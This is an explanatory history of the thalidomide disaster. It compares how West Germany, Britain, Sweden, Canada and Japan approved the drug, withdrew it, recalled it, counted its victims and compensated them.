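# The thalidomide disaster across borders: Sweden, Canada, Japan and the start of WHO drug monitoring

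## How did thalidomide, and the warning about it, cross borders?

Thalidomide is a sedative that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal put on sale in October 1957. Over the next four years, other firms sold it in dozens of countries for sleeplessness, anxiety and the nausea of early pregnancy. The drug damaged embryos, and thousands of children were born with missing or shortened limbs and other injuries. On 15 November 1961, the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz told Grünenthal that he suspected the drug was the cause. Sales stopped within a fortnight of his warning in West Germany, after about a month in Sweden, after three months in Canada and after nearly ten months in Japan. The disaster prompted the World Health Organization (WHO) to start an international system for reporting drug harms in 1968.

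Doctors call the pattern of birth defects thalidomide embryopathy. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, describes damage to the limbs (arms more often than legs), the ears, eyes and face, and internal organs such as the heart and kidneys. The dangerous period runs from about 20 to 36 days after fertilisation, when a woman may well not know that she is pregnant. A very small amount of the drug is enough to cause harm. *2017 Guide for the Management of Thalidomide Embryopathy* (Ohnishi and Hinoshita, 2017), a handbook for doctors who treat the survivors, reports that one mother in Lenz's investigation had taken two tablets to calm her nerves after her father's death.

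If two tablets can do the harm, it matters where the leftover tablets are. Withdrawal here means the decision to stop selling a drug, while recall means getting the stock back from pharmacies, hospitals and homes, which can take much longer.

### Why it seemed safe, and how it spread

The Swiss firm CIBA first made thalidomide in 1953, found no use for it and dropped it. Grünenthal made it again in 1954 and tried it as a treatment for epilepsy. It did little for epilepsy, but it put people to sleep quickly and left no hangover. Its main selling point was that, unlike barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time, it apparently did not kill people who took too much. West Germans could buy it without a prescription under the name Contergan. Ohnishi and Hinoshita report that it was nicknamed "cinema juice" because some parents gave the liquid form to their children before going out to see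 a film.

The evidence behind all this was thin. *The History of Thalidomide* describes limited laboratory studies followed by clinical trials, none of them double-blind (with neither doctor nor patient knowing who is getting the drug). A drug that adults survive in large doses may still harm an embryo. Tests on mice had shown no birth defects, but mice are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys. The Swedish pharmacologist Ulf Bergman also told Miki Agerberg in the Swedish medical journal Läkartidningen (2011) that the animal tests had not been designed to look for fetal damage.

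Bergman believes that people then did not think a drug could cross the placenta, or could be safe for the mother but severely harm the child. The Swedish physician Nils Bejerot, in *Slutrapport om neurosedynkatastrofen*, called this account a myth. He cited an expert statement from the thalidomide trials that counted 25 substances researchers had found, in the ten years before 1959, to kill or malform fetuses. Bejerot was reviewing a book co-written by the lawyer for the Swedish families, and he admitted that the book was partly one side's case. Still, a count of published findings is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that the knowledge existed even if most prescribing doctors did not have it.

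Thalidomide reached most foreign markets through licences. Ohnishi and Hinoshita count 11 countries in Europe, 7 in Africa, 17 in Asia and 11 in the Americas. In Britain, where the Distillers Company sold it from April 1958, a government committee classed it as a "new drug of proved value" after seeing marketing literature prepared by Grünenthal, the drug's German maker. The committee sorted medicines for price regulation and did no testing, according to The National Archives' *Thalidomide and society*. In Sweden, the drug company Astra, which held the Scandinavian licence, applied for approval in 1958 without running any trials of its own, and the authorities approved the drug on the basis of seven German studies, writes Kerstin Hulter Åsberg in Läkartidningen (2011). The file also mentioned a person who had swallowed 200 tablets in a suicide attempt without serious effects. British and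 Swedish officials had in effect looked at the same company's evidence, so the second approval added little to the first.

In Japan, a researcher at Dainippon Pharmaceutical read a journal article by Grünenthal's chief scientist, Heinrich Mückter, and worked out a different way of making thalidomide. Japanese law allowed patents on manufacturing processes but not on the drugs themselves, so Dainippon could sell its version, which it launched as Isomin in January 1958. Dainippon and Grünenthal were still fighting over this in court when the disaster came to light.

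The United States never approved thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, kept putting off the manufacturer, William S. Merrell, because she was worried by reports of nerve damage and by the lack of information about pregnancy. Merrell nevertheless sent the pills to American doctors in so-called trials (Lost Women of Science, 2024).

### Lenz's warning and the first withdrawals

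Nerve damage was the first harm to be noticed. German doctors and pharmacists wrote to Grünenthal about patients with lasting numbness and pain. By Bejerot's account, the company told each of them that it had never heard of such a thing, and it did not tell its foreign licensees until its critics had managed to publish in the medical press. His source had access to Grünenthal's own archive, which the German police had seized. By May 1960, thalidomide was bringing in 46 per cent of the company's income. In December 1960, a letter in the *British Medical Journal* described four patients with nerve symptoms. The makers began alerting British doctors that same month, the health minister later told Parliament, according to Hansard (1962), its official record.

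The cause of the birth defects took longer to find. In 1960 two German paediatricians presented two infants with a rare combination of malformations. The next year a professor in Kiel reported nine children with missing or severely shortened limbs at his hospital in ten months, and about 80 similar cases in a dozen other cities. In June 1961 a lawyer, Carl Schulte-Hillen, came to Lenz in Hamburg. His son and his sister's daughter had been born weeks apart with the same short arms and three-fingered hands, and he did not believe the condition was inherited.

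Lenz's difficulty was that few people can list the pills they took a year ago. Schulte-Hillen's wife at first reported taking none, though she had taken two tablets after her father's death. According to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*, the mother of a girl born without arms mentioned Contergan on 11 November, and other families soon did too. Jan Vandenbroucke writes in the James Lind Library that another clue came from a mother who had developed tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while taking the drug.

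Lenz then compared 20 mothers of malformed children with 20 mothers of healthy ones. In the first group, 18 had taken thalidomide early in pregnancy, compared with one in the second, who had taken it once. So large a difference is difficult to explain by better recall, although the study was small and a mother looking for an explanation may search her memory harder than one who is not. The case got stronger the following year, when Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, reported that the new malformations affected 0.17 per cent of newborns in Hamburg while other kinds had not become more common. If doctors had merely been recording birth defects more carefully, the other kinds would probably have increased too.

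On 15 November 1961, Lenz telephoned Mückter at Grünenthal, a call known as Lenz's warning. He said that the proof was not yet sufficient, but that the company should stop selling the drug until somebody could show it was harmless, because each month's delay would mean another 50 to 100 severely malformed children.

Grünenthal did not withdraw the drug at first. It threatened Lenz and the German authorities with a lawsuit, according to Bejerot. On 18 November Lenz presented his findings at a meeting of paediatricians, and on the 24th he met the company's representatives at the interior ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia. On the 25th the international press wrongly reported that Grünenthal had already withdrawn the drug. The next day the Sunday paper *Welt am Sonntag* ran a large article naming Contergan as the possible cause of the birth defects. Grünenthal then withdrew it, on the same day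 according to Bejerot and on 27 November according to Ohnishi and Hinoshita. Officially, the company acted out of fear of public opinion and not because of the suspected link. The timing tends to support this, since eleven days of private warnings had not led it to withdraw the drug.

Britain's withdrawal followed on 2 December, though The National Archives dates it to November. On 16 December *The Lancet* printed a letter from an Australian obstetrician, William McBride, who had independently reached the same conclusion: about one in five women who had used the drug in early pregnancy had given birth to a severely malformed child. A timeline in Läkartidningen credits McBride's report with the British withdrawal. The letter was published two weeks too late to have prompted it, although Vandenbroucke in the James Lind Library notes that McBride, like Lenz, had warned the company directly.

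Getting the tablets back was slower. On 11 December a British member of Parliament asked why hospitals were going to use up their supplies when the distributor had asked chemists to return theirs. The minister replied that he was "not aware of such an intention" (Hansard, 1961). In May 1962, more than five months after the withdrawal, the government's chief medical officer, George Godber, wrote to ask doctors to make sure that women who might still have the drug knew about the risk. He wanted to avoid "unnecessary alarm", and the official newspaper warning had deliberately called the risk "slight".

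### One substance, dozens of names

Godber's letter stressed one brand name, Distaval. Distillers had also sold thalidomide as Asmaval, Tensival, Valgis and Valgraine, but he mentioned none of these. A woman taking Asmaval, a combination product for asthma, could have read a warning about Distaval without realising that it applied to her medicine too.

Thalidomide was sold under different names in different countries, which made the warning harder to recognise. The drug was Contergan in West Germany, Distaval in Britain, Neurosedyn in Sweden, Kevadon and Talimol in Canada, and Isomin in Japan, where Dainippon also put it into a stomach remedy called Proban M. Hulter Åsberg counts more than 60 names worldwide and Bejerot about 40, with around ten in Italy alone. News agencies carried the German story around the world within days, but many doctors who read it were convinced that it had nothing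 to do with anything they prescribed. The first reports in Japan mostly used the chemical name, thalidomide, which meant little to people who knew the drug as Isomin.

Hulter Åsberg thinks the lack of a common name probably delayed the discovery itself. That seems plausible, since doctors comparing cases across borders would have had to know that two differently named pills were the same. But the names cannot explain why the public remained uninformed for long. The licensees knew what they were selling, and they or a health ministry could have told the public in one sentence that the names referred to the same drug. In Sweden, the people who could have done this understood the danger almost at once.

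### Sweden: a quick withdrawal and three months of silence

Astra launched Neurosedyn in February 1959 with advertisements and free samples for doctors. It was a prescription drug, and the product information described it as harmless to mother and child and therefore particularly suitable in pregnancy.

On 27 November 1961 a short agency notice about Contergan appeared in two big Swedish dailies, *Dagens Nyheter* and *Svenska Dagbladet*. Readers did not connect it with Neurosedyn, but Astra's chief executive did, as did the State Pharmaceutical Laboratory, which checked medicines for the national health authority, the Medical Board. Astra wrote to every doctor in the country advising against prescribing the drug to pregnant women, and within about three weeks of this first press notice it withdrew Neurosedyn from pharmacies. Bejerot dates the withdrawal to 12 December and adds that it happened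 as quietly as possible, while Ohnishi and Hinoshita date it to 18 December.

That month the head of the Medical Board, Arthur Engel, called in a few medical reporters from the major newspapers and asked them not to write about it. He reasoned that big headlines would only worry pregnant women who had already taken the drug. The story comes from a book by the medical journalist David Finer, reviewed in Läkartidningen's *Mångsidigt om medicin och medier* (2012). Finer also gives a version in which one of Engel's closest aides ran the meeting and made the same request. Hulter Åsberg adds that the Board thought Astra's withdrawal of the drug was enough. According to Bejerot, officials spoke of the risk of a "psychosis", presumably meaning a public panic, and he attributed that explanation to a guilty conscience.

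The newspapers did as they were asked. Engel's argument has some force for the women he mentioned, because a warning could not undo the effects of tablets they had already taken, but it ignores the women who still had tablets at home. Someone who became pregnant around Christmas would have reached the dangerous weeks in January, when pharmacies no longer sold Neurosedyn but she might still have had half a box. Astra's letter probably would not have helped her much, because it asked doctors not to write new prescriptions for pregnant women but did not ask them to track down everyone who had an old one. Hulter Åsberg writes that several pregnant women kept taking the drug after it was withdrawn.

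On 21 February 1962 the newspaper *Dagen* finally reported that the German Contergan and the Swedish Neurosedyn were the same drug. On 8 March *Läkartidningen* published a case report titled "A teratogenic drug?" (teratogenic means causing birth defects) and still asked the daily press, in a footnote, not to mention it. The first major newspaper warnings appeared that month.

The letter to doctors did not reliably inform even them. Barbro Westerholm, a physician who later ran Sweden's register of adverse drug reactions, was pregnant in the autumn of 1961 and had a box of Neurosedyn from a case of samples that Astra had sent her. She considered taking it but decided that her poor sleep and nausea were not bad enough, and flushed the tablets down the toilet. Her son was born healthy the following June. She told Agerberg in Läkartidningen that she did not learn how dangerous the drug was until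 three months after its withdrawal.

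## Why did Canada take three months and Japan nearly ten?

According to Ohnishi and Hinoshita, Grünenthal withdrew Contergan on 27 November 1961. Britain followed 5 days later, Sweden after 21 days, Canada after 95 and Japan after 290. Ohnishi and Hinoshita give Japan's figure as 295, but their dates are 290 days apart.

| Country | Withdrawal | Days after West Germany | What came just before it |
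|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 27 November 1961 | 0 | A Sunday newspaper named Contergan |
| Britain | 2 December 1961 | 5 | News of the German withdrawal |
| Sweden | 18 December 1961 (or 12 December) | 21 (or 15) | Astra's chief executive connected the German news with Neurosedyn |
| Canada | 2 March 1962 | 95 | The drug regulator asked the makers to withdraw |
| Japan | 13 September 1962 | 290 | Newspapers reported Japanese cases |

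The makers or sellers took the drug off the market in all five countries. They differed in how long they waited and in who, if anyone, pushed them to act.

### Canada approves the drug twice

Canadian doctors had thalidomide before their government had approved it. Merrell, the firm whose American application Frances Kelsey held up, began by giving out samples. A witness told a parliamentary committee that the first went out on 17 July 1959, according to evidence published by the House of Commons of Canada. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Thalidomide in Canada* dates the first samples to late that year. The doctors who received them counted as "clinical investigators". Merrell needed no authorisation to distribute the samples this way, according to *The Canadian Tragedy*, a history by the Thalidomide Victims Association of Canada (TVAC).

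Merrell applied for permission to sell the drug on 8 September 1960 and received it on 22 November. Officials got through a 500-page submission in under eleven weeks, according to an article in The Conversation. TVAC complains that they accepted the same information Kelsey had found insufficient, and apparently did not mind that it came from Grünenthal.

Canada's first approval is partly excusable because the letter about nerve damage in the *British Medical Journal* appeared in December 1960, a few weeks after it. But Merrell's brand, Kevadon, did not reach pharmacies until 1 April 1961, so officials had about three months to look at the drug again. In October 1961 they approved a second brand, Talimol, as the MP Colin Carrie recounted in a debate on openparliament.ca (2014). That approval is harder to excuse, because the nerve damage had by then been in the medical press for ten months.

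### What Canadian officials did between December and March

Merrell maintained that it first heard about the birth defects on 29 November 1961. Canadian health officials heard two days later, according to a contemporary *Globe and Mail* story cited in The Conversation. Britain withdrew the drug at about the same time.

Over the next three months, the government let sales continue, and most of the action came from Merrell. The company wrote to Canadian doctors in December to warn them against giving the drug to pregnant women, and sent a second letter in February. The Thalidomide Survivors' Task Group's *Statement of Claim* (2021), from a lawsuit against the federal government, describes both letters. It presents only one side's case, but the survivors had no obvious reason to invent a warning that reflects well on the company. The claim also counts 18 references in British and European medical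 journals between December and February that linked thalidomide to severe birth defects.

No wording could have made Merrell's letters work well, because a doctor could follow the advice exactly and still prescribe Kevadon to a woman who did not yet know she was pregnant.

In July 1962 the health minister, J. Waldo Monteith, denied that the government had delayed and said the reports of safety problems had been "sketchy". That is a fair description of the first days of December 1961, since Lenz had said his proof was not yet sufficient. It is less fair after 16 December, when *The Lancet* printed McBride's letter from Australia. *The Conversation* asks how long it would have taken a Canadian official to contact McBride.

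Companies, not governments, withdrew the drug in West Germany and Britain, so the same article's question about whether those two governments would have acted on sketchy information is misplaced. But this correction doesn't seem to help Monteith's defence, because Distillers withdrew a profitable product within a week of the German news, based on much the same reports as Ottawa had.

C. A. Morrell ran the Food and Drug Directorate, the part of the health department that approved medicines. After the withdrawal, several doctors wrote to the government to protest. Morrell told one of them that there was "every possibility" thalidomide could come back if the medical profession took a stand, and he encouraged the doctor to get colleagues to write too. The Conversation takes the letter from a book by Henning Sjöström and Robert Nilsson. If the letter is typical of Morrell's thinking, he still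 regarded the matter as open after his own office had asked for the withdrawal, which would help explain why the request took so long.

Morrell told a parliamentary committee in 1964 that the hazard lay in "the inability to control the user of thalidomide" once it was on the market, and mentioned the medicine cabinet at home. The Conversation interprets this as blaming patients. It is also a good argument against Canada's response in December 1961, because a letter telling doctors who should not take a drug offers little protection if nobody can control who takes it.

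### A request, and then a law

Canada's drug directorate could not order a company to withdraw a drug. *Regulating Prescription Drugs For Patient Safety* (Herder, Gibson and colleagues, 2013) explains that the two manufacturers withdrew thalidomide voluntarily on 2 March 1962, at the directorate's request. The lack of legal power is a poor explanation for the delay, because the manufacturers complied when asked and the directorate could have asked them in December 1961.

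Merrell might have refused. It moved slowly in the United States, where, according to US Thalidomide Survivors (2023), it took four months after the German withdrawal to drop its application and more than six to try to stop doctors from handing out the pills. But a refusal in December would at least have shown the directorate that it needed more power, and there is no sign that the directorate asked Merrell before March.

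The directorate's limited legal powers mattered more after sales officially ended. Herder and colleagues write that most of the thalidomide in Canada had been given out as free samples, which the directorate had no legal control over. Inspectors did not check on the withdrawal until April. Some pharmacies still had the drug in mid-May, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a survivor from a small town told a parliamentary committee that a loaf of bread could sit on the shelves there for two years, and that many people like her were born after the drug was supposed to be gone.

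New Zealand had a similar problem, even though thalidomide's makers recalled it early, on 4 December 1961. Klausen found that the health department did not order the remaining stock destroyed until 27 July 1962. Officials were still seizing it from pharmacies and hospitals in August.

Monteith brought a bill to amend the Food and Drugs Act before the House of Commons in October 1962 and told members that thalidomide was the reason. The amendment, dated 4 December 1962, allowed companies to distribute samples only under "prescribed conditions". It also banned the sale of any drug on a new list, which included thalidomide. Parliament did not give the directorate the power to order a recall, although officials recognised that they could not rely on manufacturers to cooperate. The regulator still lacked that power half a century later, when Herder and colleagues wrote.

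The ministry also asked the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons to study how Canada approved drugs. The college suggested watching for side effects after a drug had gone on sale, according to *Faint Warning*, a report by the broadcaster CBC.

Herder and colleagues call Canada the last developed country to remove thalidomide from the market. Japan was later by more than six months.

### Japan: two hours to approve, ten months to withdraw

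Japan's health ministry had an internal rule that it could approve well-known medicines on paperwork alone if companies in Europe or America were already making and selling them. It approved thalidomide after less than two hours of review, according to *サリドマイド薬害について* (2010) ("On the harm caused by thalidomide"), a statement by the Ishizue Foundation, which supports the Japanese victims. But no country was selling thalidomide at the time. Grünenthal was still preparing its launch, so there was no foreign experience to justify the short review.

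Dainippon sold its thalidomide, Isomin, without a prescription. Hovhannisyan, in *サリドマイド事件* ("The thalidomide affair"), reproduces a newspaper advertisement from January 1958 that promised that users need not worry about side effects and invited people to buy it freely at the pharmacy. Twelve tablets cost 150 yen. Letters to doctors, Canada's main protection in the winter of 1961, would not have protected many of Isomin's users.

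Lenz's warning reached Dainippon on 4 December 1961, and two days later the company consulted the health ministry. Dainippon kept selling the drug on the grounds that the warning had no scientific basis.

It is not clear who first made that judgement. The journalist Shuji Kawamata (2022), in *サリドマイド事件の歴史的資料* ("Historical materials on the thalidomide affair"), attributes it to the company, which consulted the ministry but kept selling. The Ishizue Foundation attributes it to the ministry and says the drug companies continued sales on that basis. Neither source is neutral, since Kawamata campaigned for the families during their lawsuit and the foundation was created through the settlement. Kawamata's version has better support because he cites the trial record and Dainippon's own company history. The two accounts are easy to reconcile if Dainippon had already made the judgement when it consulted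 the ministry, and officials agreed or merely raised no objection. Each side could then later attribute the judgement to the other.

Hovhannisyan adds that Dainippon stopped advertising the drug but did not recall it. Halting the advertising suggests that the company was less sure the warning was unfounded than its official reason implied.

The public might have learned of the danger in December 1961, when the Bonn bureau chief of the *Asahi Shimbun*, one of Japan's biggest newspapers, sent home an article related to thalidomide. The paper did not print it. Many years later he told Kawamata that he was sorry for the victims, but that this was something like hindsight. Kawamata counts the unpublished article among the reasons the harm spread. He may be right, although the article would have had to name Isomin to do more good than the earlier agency reports.

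On 17 May 1962 the *Asahi* reported on the harm from thalidomide. The manufacturers stopped their shipments but did not withdraw the drug, so pharmacies were free to sell what they had. Ohnishi and Hinoshita report that Dainippon's president, Tokujiro Miyatake, wrote to distributors that sales should continue even though the company would stop shipping. This situation lasted nearly four more months.

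Tadashi Kajii, who taught paediatrics at Hokkaido University, ended them more or less by accident of where he spoke. His short report on seven malformed children appeared in *The Lancet* on 21 July, and sales in Japan went on. On 26 August he presented the same cases to a regional meeting of paediatricians in Sapporo. The newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* picked up the story within two days, with a headline saying that five of the seven mothers had taken the drug, and other papers followed. Dainippon decided to withdraw thalidomide on 13 September. (Hovhannisyan dates the end of sales to August, but she too names the *Yomiuri* article as the trigger.)

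The recall was slow and incomplete. Kawamata cites a trade paper's finding that some pharmacies were still selling thalidomide in August 1963, almost a year after the withdrawal. One package of Isomin powder, now in a university archive in Tokyo, was still in a hospital pharmacy in 1972.

### What each country was waiting for

Kajii's seven cases from Hokkaido were weaker evidence than Lenz already had, so they should not have persuaded a Japanese official who found no scientific basis in Lenz's work. The new facts in August were that the children were Japanese and that newspaper readers knew about them.

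Canada's directorate acted on reports from abroad without waiting for a domestic scandal of this kind, though it wanted many reports first. Japan's ministry relied on foreign experience to approve the drug quickly in 1957, but gave such experience much less weight in 1961, when several countries had stopped selling the drug.

Monteith and Dainippon thought that sales could continue until somebody had shown that the drug was harmful, whereas Lenz had asked Grünenthal to stop until somebody had shown that it was safe. Which rule is better depends on the medicine. If a drug is keeping people alive, withdrawing it over a false alarm can kill them, so it makes sense to ask for strong evidence first. But thalidomide was used mostly to help people sleep, and Japan had other drugs for that. About 140 sleeping drugs were licensed there and around 40 were on sale, according to a newspaper count from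 September 1962 that Kawamata cites. Of 15 leading products that anyone could buy, nine contained no thalidomide.

The one real argument for keeping thalidomide available was that patients at risk of an overdose would have been safer with it than with barbiturates. That justified letting hospitals give it to those patients under supervision, but not selling it over the counter to women who might be pregnant.

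Neither government made much use of the power it had to stop sales. Canada's directorate could only ask for sales to stop, and it waited three months to do so. The Japanese ministry's legal position is less clear. In 1974 the ministry promised that it would in future act promptly to cancel approvals, stop sales and recall drugs, and a 1979 revision of the law turned most of its promises into legal duties or powers, so its authority may have been doubtful in 1962. But Dainippon asked for the ministry's opinion two days after hearing the warning, and the company would have found it difficult to ignore being told firmly to stop.

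### Who accepted responsibility

The first Japanese family sued Dainippon in Nagoya in June 1963. Other families followed and also sued the state, and eventually 63 families had cases before eight courts. The state and the companies disputed both that thalidomide had caused the injuries and that they had been negligent, and they were still doing so when oral hearings opened in Tokyo in February 1971, more than nine years after Lenz's warning. Kawamata knows of no other government in a developed country that fought victims over whether the drug was the cause.

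By then European cases were ending in settlements, beginning with West Germany's in December 1970, and Japan was facing criticism from abroad. The defendants proposed a settlement in December 1973, and the two sides signed one on 13 October 1974. The state and the manufacturers acknowledged that thalidomide had caused the injuries and accepted responsibility. They agreed to pay up to 40 million yen to each of the most severely affected victims and to guarantee the long-term payments against inflation.

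Ministry papers that Kawamata later obtained show that the companies were at first going to pay two thirds of the bill and the state one third. Dainippon argued that this was unfair, because the state had been as good as a joint offender since Lenz's warning, and it eventually got the split changed to half each. The company was trying to save money, so its argument proves little by itself. But the ministry accepted the equal split, which it would have had less reason to do if its officials had played no part in the decision to keep selling the drug.

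Many of the families' supporters were dissatisfied because they thought the wording on responsibility and apology was vague. Kawamata himself doubted whether the settlement was just.

Canadian families got less than that. No case reached a verdict, and the families settled with the companies one by one, under orders not to discuss the amounts. In 1987 the War Amputations of Canada, an organisation for amputees, set up a task force to press the government for compensation. In its 1989 report to Parliament, the task force argued that doctors, pharmacists and patients had been "entitled to the assumption that reasonable precautions had been taken". The organisation's *War Amps presses government to do the right thing* repeats the charge that officials licensed the drug carelessly and were negligent in recognising its effects so late. The government made one-off payments to survivors from 1991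 and began annual ones in 2015. According to TVAC, the government has never formally acknowledged its share of the responsibility.

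## How many people were harmed, and how many because of delay?

In 1991 the Canadian government paid compensation to 109 people with thalidomide injuries. Its 1963 survey had found only 74 living children. Because thalidomide causes these injuries before birth, the number of survivors can only fall with time, so the survey must have missed at least 35 people.

Much of the confusion about victim numbers comes from mixing up three counts. The largest is of all affected births, including children who were stillborn or died in infancy. The second is of recognised victims, the people whom a settlement, a government scheme or an official register has accepted. The third is of people still living, and it can be larger than an old count of recognised victims. In Britain, Distillers compensated 62 children in 1968 and another 367 in 1973, a total of 429. The Thalidomide Trust's *About Thalidomide*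 gives the number of beneficiaries alive today as 430. The number alive today is higher because more victims have been recognised since 1973 than have died.

### Canada: 115 births or more than 400?

The Canadian survey began in the months after the withdrawal. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Evaluation of the Thalidomide Survivors Contribution Program 2015 to 2019* (2020), the health department worked with provinces, hospitals, professional associations and physicians to find affected children, and the resulting register held 115 cases. J. F. Webb's 1963 study reports that all 115 were born in 1961 or 1962, and that 74 were alive, 33 had died and 8 were stillborn. The Agency's evaluation incorrectly calls all 115 "survivors", including the 41 who had died or were stillborn.

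A search through doctors and hospitals mostly finds children whose doctors already suspect the drug, and Merrell's free samples would often have left no pharmacy record to remind anyone of it. Merrell had been distributing the samples since July 1959, so affected children could have been born from about March 1960, before the period Webb covered. He may also have missed some early deaths. About 31 per cent of his liveborn children had died, whereas the Thalidomide Victims Association of Canada's *Congenital Malformations* puts deaths before the first birthday at almost 40 per cent.

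Canada has recognised just over 150 survivors since 1991: the original 109, about 25 more under a scheme that opened in 2015, and 18 under its successor, according to Health Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026). If the same share of affected babies survived as in Webb's study, 150 survivors would imply about 235 affected births. If two thirds of the children died, the total would be about 450. A later estimate of more than 400 Canadian births is therefore possible only if babies died far more often than Webb found or many survivors never came forward.

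### Japan: 253, 309 and about 1,000

By 1975 the court settlement and a health ministry committee had confirmed 253 Japanese victims. The number later rose to 309 because people could still apply. Kawamata notes that the settlement has no closing date and believes a few victims have still not applied. The rehabilitation specialist Ryoji Kayamori reported that 294 of the 309 were alive in 2015 (talk in Hinoshita's *Proceedings of the International Symposium on Thalidomide Embryopathy in Tokyo, 2015*, 2017).

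The total number of affected births was probably much higher. Kawamata estimates about 1,000, with two thirds of the children stillborn or dead soon after birth. He adds that researchers' estimates were broadly similar, and that the manufacturers could make their own from their sales. The settlement paid nothing for the children who had died. Their families raised the question in February 1974, but the two sides never discussed it. By then more than ten years had passed, and few parents could have proved what had killed their baby.

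Kawamata suspects that some of the "stillborn" children were born alive at home, and that midwives or others let them suffocate because of their injuries. He points out that only about 30 per cent of affected children survived in Japan, compared with roughly half in Europe, and that only one Japanese survivor has severe leg injuries. Kayamori thinks severe leg injuries may instead be rare because smaller doses confined the damage mostly to the arms. Japanese women took 25 or at most 50 milligrams at a time, while doses of 100 milligrams were common in West Germany.

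A lower dose would not explain the poor survival, however, and if anything should have improved it. Kawamata's suspicion therefore deserves to be taken seriously, but the 30 per cent is only as reliable as the estimated total of 1,000 on which it is based. The Thalidomide Victims Association of Canada's *What is thalidomide?* also mentions suspected infanticides, as well as births that were not properly registered.

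### The six countries compared

Sweden's numbers are more consistent. *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* (Ghassemi Jahani, Danielson and colleagues, 2014) reports about 150 affected births between 1959 and 1962. A third of the children died, mostly as newborns, leaving about 100 survivors. The survivors' association had 108 members when the researchers contacted them (in about 2007, judging by the participants' ages). The small excess makes sense because doctors diagnosed some people later.

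TVAC counts 17 recognised victims in the United States. The American trials included 20,000 people, among them an estimated 207 pregnant women, according to WHO's *Thalidomide Embryopathy* (2014), the report of an expert meeting on diagnosis.

| Country | All affected births | Per 100,000 births | Recognised victims | People living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | About 5,000 (the usual round estimate) | About 100 | — | More than in any other country (Hinoshita, 2017) |
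| Britain | Over 2,000 (estimate) | Over 50 | 429 by 1973 (The Thalidomide Trust) | 430 (The Thalidomide Trust, undated) |
| Sweden | About 150 (Ghassemi Jahani and colleagues, 2014) | 36 | At least 108 | 108 in about 2007 (Ghassemi Jahani and colleagues) |
| Canada | 115 (Webb, 1963) or over 400 (later estimate) | 12 or over 40 | Just over 150 since 1991 (Public Health Agency of Canada, 2020; Health Canada, 2026) | 133 in June 2026 (Health Canada) |
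| Japan | About 1,000 (Kawamata, 2022) | 10 | 309 (Hinoshita, 2017) | 294 in 2015 (Hinoshita) |
| United States | Unknown | 0.1 (recognised victims only) | 17 (TVAC, undated) | — |

The rates are based on rounded national birth totals for the years when most affected children were born: 4.9 million in West Germany (1958–62), 3.7 million in Britain and 420,000 in Sweden (both 1959–62), 950,000 in Canada (1961–62), 9.8 million in Japan (1959–64) and 17 million in the United States (1959–62). The West German rate is at least plausible, since Lenz and Knapp found the new malformations in 170 of every 100,000 newborns in Hamburg.

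Japan had more affected births than Sweden and Canada combined, but the lowest rate of the five countries that sold the drug. Sweden stopped sales eleven weeks before Canada, but its rate is three times the one from Webb's count. The length of time on sale helps explain this difference, since Swedish pharmacies had sold Neurosedyn for almost three years and Canadian ones had sold Kevadon for eleven months. A country's total depends heavily on how widely people used thalidomide before anyone knew about the danger, so it is a poor measure of the harm caused by delay.

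Sales would make a better denominator than births, since most pregnant women never took the drug. But sales by weight can mislead, because a kilogram of thalidomide makes 10,000 doses of 100 milligrams or 40,000 Japanese tablets of 25 milligrams. Kawamata reports harm from a single dose of 18 milligrams, the amount in three tablets of the stomach remedy Proban M, and Lenz suspected that timing mattered more than dose. The best denominator would therefore be the number of women who took any thalidomide during the dangerous weeks of pregnancy. In Japan, the share of pregnant women who did so may have been fairly low, because many people there thought morning sickness was something to put up with.

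The American trials come closest to giving such a number. There were 17 victims among 207 pregnant women, or about one in twelve, compared with McBride's figure of one in five among women who took the drug early in pregnancy. The American rate may be lower only because many of the 207 women took the drug after the dangerous weeks of pregnancy, but it could also be lower because some victims were never recognised.

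Worldwide totals are even less certain. The Thalidomide Trust gives more than 10,000 affected births and the Canadian association 15,000. The Trust also mentions a figure of 100,000 that includes lost pregnancies, but nobody could have counted the miscarriages. *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia* describes the estimates as varying widely.

### Who counts as a victim?

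Limb defects are surprisingly common without thalidomide. According to WHO, a Boston hospital programme in the 1970s, 1980s and early 1990s found them in 69 per 100,000 births, which is higher than the thalidomide rate for any country in the table except West Germany. Lenz could see the epidemic because the defects he was studying were so unusual. There were eight cases in 6,000 births within a year, after a single reported case between 1930 and 1955. A doctor with one injured baby and no prescription had much less evidence.

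The prescription was often missing. Some combination products did not list thalidomide among their ingredients, and mothers' memories were unreliable. Up to half of the British Trust's beneficiaries had mothers who denied knowing that they had taken the drug. Several genetic conditions also produce similar injuries. Holt-Oram syndrome affects the arms and heart, and Okihiro syndrome affects the arms and eye movements. Doctors in the 1960s had no genetic test for either.

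These problems can make the count too high or too low. A child with Holt-Oram syndrome may have been put on a thalidomide register, while one with less typical-looking injuries may have been left off. In Japan, 59 of the 309 recognised victims have damaged hearing without short arms. A doctor could easily miss such children, especially when newspapers were full of pictures of missing limbs.

The statement that it is "impossible to say with any certainty" what a thalidomide deformity is comes from a British government report of 1964. A speaker quoted it at the WHO meeting in 2014, and Ohnishi and Hinoshita mistakenly present it as the meeting's conclusion. The experts at the meeting were more hopeful. They tried out a computer program from St George's, University of London, in which users answer questions about family history and the mother's medicines, then 64 questions about the injuries.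 Features that rarely occur without thalidomide earn more points. The program gave high scores to people with clear exposure and much lower ones to uncertain cases.

One problem was that the program's developers had relied partly on the records of Trust beneficiaries, whose exposure to thalidomide was often only assumed. Because the program might repeat those earlier guesses, the experts wanted to test it on about 200 people whose mothers had almost certainly taken the drug at the relevant time.

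Canada added an algorithm of this kind to its eligibility rules in 2019. Until then, applicants had needed a settlement with the drug company, documents showing that their mother took the drug, or a place on the 1963 register. Under those rules, the government accepted 25 of 193 new applicants from 2015. Under the new rules, described in the Government of Canada's *The Canadian Thalidomide Survivors Support Program (CTSSP)* (2019), an applicant must have been born in Canada between 3 December 1957 and 21 December 1967, with injuries consistent with thalidomide. The algorithm then estimates the probability that thalidomide caused them, and a committee of medical and legal experts reviews the whole file.

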